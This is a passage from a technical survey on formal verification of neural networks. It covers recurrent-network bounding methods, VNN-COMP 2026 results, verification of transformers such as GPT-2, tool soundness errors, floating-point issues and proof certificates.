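The MNIST experiments compared SparseStar with POPQORN and auto_LiRPA, a general library for linear bound propagation, on one LSTM and one GRU network. SparseStar with linear programs proved the most cases on both networks. auto_LiRPA matched it at small radii but proved fewer cases at larger ones, and POPQORN was the least precise. On the LSTM network, even SparseStar with fast range estimates proved more cases than auto_LiRPA at a radius of 0.025.

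All these sequences had at most two steps, which is too few to test how errors build up in the cell state or how quickly the linear programs slow down as the star gains variables. The comparison is good evidence that stars can bound a gated cell more tightly than a single pair of planes, but it is not evidence that the same ranking holds at 10 or 20 steps.

### Splitting curved neurons at influential time steps

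Lin and Hong add splitting to POPQORN's bounds. The method described earlier for ReLU networks, which splits the five most influential neurons in order of time, also works for tanh and LSTM gates. It allows up to 31 splits, the number in a complete tree with five levels.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds less for tanh than for ReLU. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, the two lines in this method enclose an area of 1, and splitting at zero eliminates it. For tanh over the same range, the area between the best lines is about 0.22, and splitting at zero reduces it to 0.16.

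In this example, splitting near 0.6 or −0.6 leaves an area of about 0.15, which is smaller than splitting at zero leaves. Lin and Hong therefore search for the split point that leaves the smallest total area, and use it in their LSTM tests.

Splitting still helped many tanh networks. The table shows how many of 50 CIFAR-10 images it recovered, meaning that it proved the radius at which plain bound propagation had first failed:

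| Steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| 12 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

With 16 units and up to 24 steps, these numbers are higher than for ReLU networks of the same size, although each split removes less error. Tanh bounds are tighter before splitting, so a small improvement may be enough to complete the proof. With 64 units, ReLU networks did better at every length because five small improvements matter less among many neurons. On pen strokes with 45 steps, splitting recovered 16 of 50 cases for tanh networks with 16 units and one case for those with 128.

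The LSTM networks were small and read MNIST images in at most 7 steps. Each cell gives the number of recovered images and the number for which plain bound propagation had failed:

| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
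| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

At one step and 32 units, splitting recovered nearly all the failures. At 7 steps it recovered fewer than a third at every size.

Splitting always took longer than plain bound propagation, and the extra time grew with sequence length because every split requires new bounds for all later steps. Splitting also took consistently longer for tanh than for ReLU, because a split makes a ReLU neuron linear, while the verifier still has to fit new lines to each half of a tanh curve. Ranking the neurons took about the same time for both activation functions and happened only once per input, so most of the extra time went into checking the cases that splitting produced.

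## How large a network and how large an input set can be verified

Researchers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters and of recurrent networks with two memory units, but neither number is a good measure of how hard the proof was.

### Measures of scale

The difficulty of a verification problem depends on the number of unstable neurons, the number of perturbed input values, the perturbation radius and, for a recurrent network, the number of time steps. The number of parameters determines how much memory the weights need, and the time limit and the hardware determine whether a slow proof finishes. The training method can also make a network easier to verify, for example by penalising loose bounds.

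Parameter count alone is a misleading measure of how hard a network is to verify. In VGG16, about 124 million of the 138 million parameters belong to three fully connected layers, which contain only 8,192 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU neurons, so most of the parameters add little to the difficulty. Published tests of VGG16 have used input sets ranging from a tiny line segment with one free variable, in 2020, to sets in which all 150,528 input values can change.

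Two benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* show a similar contrast. Five tools solved all 32 problems on a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. The other benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Its network has six inputs and is listed with 275 parameters, but only two tools proved any of its 68 true properties.

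The number of unstable neurons can change even when the function stays the same. If the input $y$ of a ReLU neuron always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs $y$. The expression

$$2+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-y)$$

also equals $y$, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. ReluSplitter, a program by Li and Nguyen, destabilises neurons in existing networks to create harder tests with the same correct answers. On the resulting benchmark of 120 problems, α,β-CROWN solved all of them. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds without any splitting, solved 52.

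### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. An instance is one network with one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 images can allow about 100 seconds per image. Each team chooses one of three cloud computers of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card. The other two have graphics cards, one with 16 GB of memory and the other with 24 GB.

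For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points for correct and wrong answers so that the best tool scores 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Tools get no bonus for speed. Benchmarks go in the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for them, and in the extended track otherwise.

Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. In 2026, eleven teams submitted 13 tools. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, which contained 3,373 instances, and the extended track shrank from 9 benchmarks to 6, which contained 245 instances.

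The table shows the four leading tools of 2026 and the three based mainly on star sets.

| Tool | Main method | Place, 2025 | Place, 2026 | Score, 2026 (of 2,400) | Instances solved, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | several, including star sets | – | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
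| NeuralSAT | logical search with linear bounds | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | star sets | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| n2v | star sets | – | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| nnenum | star sets | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 |

n2v is a Python successor to NNV. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it combines zonotopes, star sets, optimised linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics card. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track.

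The ranking is not a neutral comparison of methods. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and teams may tune their tools to each benchmark. nnenum runs only on CPUs, and NNV uses a GPU only for its sampling method. But the gap between the leaders and the star-based tools is probably too large for these factors to explain fully, and it is widest on large image classifiers.

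### Results on convolutional networks

These are the main convolutional benchmarks of 2026. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Radius | Solved by the best tool | Of which proofs | Solved by NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | not stated | 160 of 200 | 127 | 105 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | not stated | 178 of 200 | 139 | 90 |
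| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | not stated | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | varies by pixel | 99 of 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Malware images | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | not stated | 150 of 150 | 121 | 136 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | not stated | 8,112 | not stated | 66 of 72 | 66 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 1 to 15 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0 |

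Vibecheck solved the most TinyImageNet problems, one more than α,β-CROWN. On the other six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN came first or shared first place.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark measures performance on harder images, because its proposers removed images that the basic CROWN method could handle and kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of ordinary images can be verified.

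NNV uses the sampling method described earlier when a network is too large for star sets. Its results do not separate these statistical answers from proofs, so some of its 93 "unsat" answers on CIFAR-100 could be statistical.

α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The largest input sets are far beyond the 3,000 free values in StarV's VGG16 test, at least in the number of values. But the description of the benchmark does not state the radius, so the result does not show whether the changes are large enough to matter. NNV and nnenum also entered this benchmark and solved none of it.

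In the MetaRoom benchmark, each pixel can take any value between its lowest and highest during a tiny camera movement, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres. The resulting input set is still small, although thousands of values can vary. The star-based tools NNV and n2v did well on this benchmark, both solving 96 instances.

The traffic-sign networks round most of their weights and activations to −1 or 1, so a tiny change to a neuron's input can flip its output from one value to the other. No tool proved any property of these networks. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and left nine cases open.

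### Networks trained for verification

Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness is easy to prove, and one of the new 2026 benchmarks uses six such networks. Before choosing the 60 instances, Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. These results are more representative than the competition scores because they include easy images as well as hard ones. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

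| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

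Verification rarely times out at a radius of 8/255, but training a network for that radius makes it much less accurate. It classifies only 57% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 84% for the same design trained for 2/255. At 8/255, better verifiers could raise certified accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

At 2/255, the verifier affects the comparison more. α,β-CROWN certifies a lower accuracy for the wide network than for the narrow one, but it has more than twice as many timeouts on the wide network. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrow one 72.6%, so the wide network might be the more robust of the two.

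The competition instances were chosen to include many difficult cases from these networks. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, 27 of them with proofs. NNV found three counterexamples and no proofs.

### The missing recurrent benchmark

None of the competition's 25 benchmarks in 2025 contained a recurrent network, nor did any 2026 benchmark whose network the organisers describe. The 2026 results include two extended-track benchmarks without a description, one on adaptive cruise control and one on a multimodal network named "smart turn". The two tools that solved "smart turn" found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so the competition produced no proof for that network.

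α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all support recurrent layers, so tool support is not the obstacle. Even the competition's time-series benchmark uses convolutional networks, which predict the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings over a fixed window of time steps. NNV, n2v and nnenum each solved all of the benchmark's 62 instances.

Results for recurrent networks therefore come from separate studies with different networks, radii and computers. There is no common test to show which method is best or how much the field improves from year to year.

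### The largest verified cases

The table lists the largest cases of each kind from the competition and the studies described in earlier sections. Which cases count as largest is a matter of judgement, since a case can be large by one measure and small by another.

| Kind of network | Size | Free input values | Radius | Result | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, every pixel | VGG16, 138 million parameters | up to 150,528 | not stated | 18 of 18 proved | 20-minute average limit |
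| Classifier, every pixel, certified training | CNN-7 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 35.5% of images proved | 1,000-second limit |
| Classifier, few pixels | VGG16, 138 million parameters | 3,000 | 0.001/255 | one image analysed | 2.1 hours |
| Segmentation | U-Net for kidney scans | under 3% of voxels | – | bounds on how many labels can change | – |
| Video | small network, 4 frames | every pixel | 3/255 | 7 of 10 proved | 38 seconds |
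| ReLU recurrent, star sets | two layers of 4 memory units, 20 steps | 800 | 0.01 | 21 of 25 proved | 509 seconds |
| ReLU recurrent, invariants | 7 memory units, 110 steps | varies by phase | ranges of evidence | 27 of 30 solved | 100-minute limit |
| LSTM, images | 128 units, 4 steps | 784 | 0.012 | 93 of 100 proved | under 7 seconds |
| LSTM, speech | two layers of 32 units, about 15 frames | whole recording | 1/10,000 of the peak | 72% proved | – |
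| Vision transformer | about 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved | 100-second limit |

The table leaves out sampling-based segmentation results, which reach 65.9 million parameters but are not proofs. It also leaves out RnnVerify's 180-step result because the dispute about that tool's answers is unresolved. Lin and Hong's networks are not included because their experiments measured small improvements in the certified radius. The star-based comparison for GRU networks stopped at two steps.

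Today's language models are far larger than any network in the table. Gemma 2 2B, a small, openly released model from Google, has more than 2 billion parameters, at least 14 times as many as VGG16 and 26,000 times as many as the vision transformer. The largest openly released models have about a trillion parameters. In single precision, a trillion weights take 4 TB, while the graphics card with the most memory in the competition has 24 GB.

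Standard tools for linear bound propagation keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single graphics card. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread this data over several cards by adapting two techniques from large-model training for use in the software behind α,β-CROWN. This removes one limit on size but does not tighten the bounds.

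### Transformers and state-space models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have largely replaced recurrent networks for text. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector called an embedding. Its attention layers compare every token with others by multiplying vectors. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average information from the tokens.

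Each comparison multiplies two quantities that are uncertain to the verifier, as in an LSTM gate. The softmax weights also depend on one another, because they must add up to 1. Suppose that three weights lie in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower limits already add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first weight is therefore 0.2 larger than the second, although the ranges taken separately would allow the two to be equal.

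The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine after training. With all 3,072 input values allowed to change by up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the properties and n2v proved 10%. The filtering described earlier had already removed the easiest images.

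In safeNLP, the competition's text benchmark, a language model turns sentences into embeddings, but the verifier checks only a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest transformer study. It uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, sets in which products of variables can also scale the generators. These sets can represent the product of two uncertain values exactly, which an ordinary star cannot.

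The method was also applied to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. The input set allows the embeddings of all tokens to change slightly at once. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so an input set of this size contains no other sentence.

The guarantees for the first layer are proofs. Earlier research had described two attention heads as detecting repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues proved for all 60 test prompts that the token receiving the most attention from one head stays the same, but they could prove this for the other head on only one prompt.

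The results for the whole network are weaker. To keep the number of generators from growing rapidly, the method replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation around the original input. It estimates the approximation error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues call their results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but an error estimated from samples is not a proven bound. They also describe a looser, provable bound as a fallback. On a GPT-2 version with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample, while sampling and attacks suggested that up to 90.9% might hold.

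Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the error from linking layers by verifying one layer at a time. They ask how far a simpler network used to interpret a layer of GPT-2 can differ from the original over a set of similar sentences. They build each layer's set from sampled internal values because current verifiers cannot carry the original input set through the full model. The proof for each layer therefore covers only that layer's set, which is not proven to contain every value the earlier layers can produce.

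Even a better verifier cannot prove a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases, and for those sentences the property that the prediction stays the same is false.

Another approach is to change the model to make a proof possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized model with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model under constraints. It verifies a three-connection circuit that handles quotation marks, over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

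*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that formal methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible.

State-space models are a newer alternative to transformers. Like recurrent networks, they carry a hidden state from token to token, but the update is mostly linear. This should help a verifier, because linear steps add no approximation error. The competition has not tested this, since none of its described benchmarks contains a state-space model.

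### Wrong answers in the competition

A list of verified sizes is only as reliable as the tools behind it. In the regular track of 2026, the organisers counted 1,135 incorrect answers:

| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count of wrong answers includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, had a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. Most of the errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum occurred on safeNLP, where nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers but lost 8,100 for 54 wrong ones. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" instead of wrongly, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

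ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but some of these proofs may be false. A false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound answers because it excludes most images with known counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. On another benchmark, it gave wrong answers for seven of the eight violated properties. Its transformer proofs may still be correct, but they need independent confirmation before they can count as a record.

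### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a tool claims to have proved a property that has a hidden counterexample, the counterexample shows that the claim is wrong, even if no other tool finds the violation.

In 2025, every property in the benchmark had a counterexample. A tool that never reported a proof could therefore make no mistake. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties on two networks, one of which has residual connections. These are the results on its 60 properties:

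| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples, but one wrong answer cost it first place on this benchmark. PyRAT found only 7 of at least 45 counterexamples, although it made no errors.

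The organisers plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions. SAT ReLU, another benchmark with known answers, encodes 100 logic puzzles of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof. Four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 incorrect answers.

### Floating-point error

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about a deployed network, because computers round numbers. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, since neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart. Therefore

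$$(10^8+1)-10^8=0,\qquad (10^8-10^8)+1=1 .$$

With real numbers, both results are 1. So two programs that add the same terms in a different order can give different outputs for the same network and input. Szász and colleagues showed that a proof about real numbers may not hold on actual hardware, and such differences are one reason.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Suppose outputs of at least 1 are unsafe and the largest possible output is 0.99995. The network is safe, but earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly. One tool could have received points for proving the property while another received points for a "counterexample" with output 0.99995.

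The organisers tightened this rule in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the input set, and the organisers recompute its output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. This makes the decisions reproducible, although a different computer might still produce a different result in borderline cases.

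A verifier can account for rounding in its bounds, as GPUPoly does by rounding outward. PyRAT's developers guarantee floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU, but not on a computer with a GPU, which is what PyRAT ran on in the 2026 competition.

### Certificates that another program can check

A proof could be checked, as a counterexample can, if the verifier also produced a certificate. For branch and bound, the certificate can list the splits and, for each subproblem, a combination of inequalities that rules out a violation.

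Take the earlier network $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, with both inputs between −2 and 2 and unsafe outputs from 2.5 upward. For the subproblem $y_1<0$, the certificate would use three facts:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)=0,\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)\le1+\tfrac12y_2,\qquad y_2\le2 .$$

Adding the first two and half of the third gives $z\le2$, which contradicts $z\ge2.5$. The certificate stores the multipliers 1, 1 and ½. A checker only has to confirm the three facts and add them with these multipliers, using exact fractions. It does not search, so it can be a much shorter and simpler program than the verifier.

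The proof certificate grows with the number of subproblems, which averaged more than 200,000 in β-CROWN's fastest runs on a small CIFAR-10 network. Several groups, including the NeuralSAT team, have published methods for producing these certificates, and the competition's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring one for every "unsat" answer. Checking a certificate would expose errors in the verifier's search and arithmetic, but the certificate would still assume that the network computes with real numbers, so rounding in the deployed network would need a separate bound.
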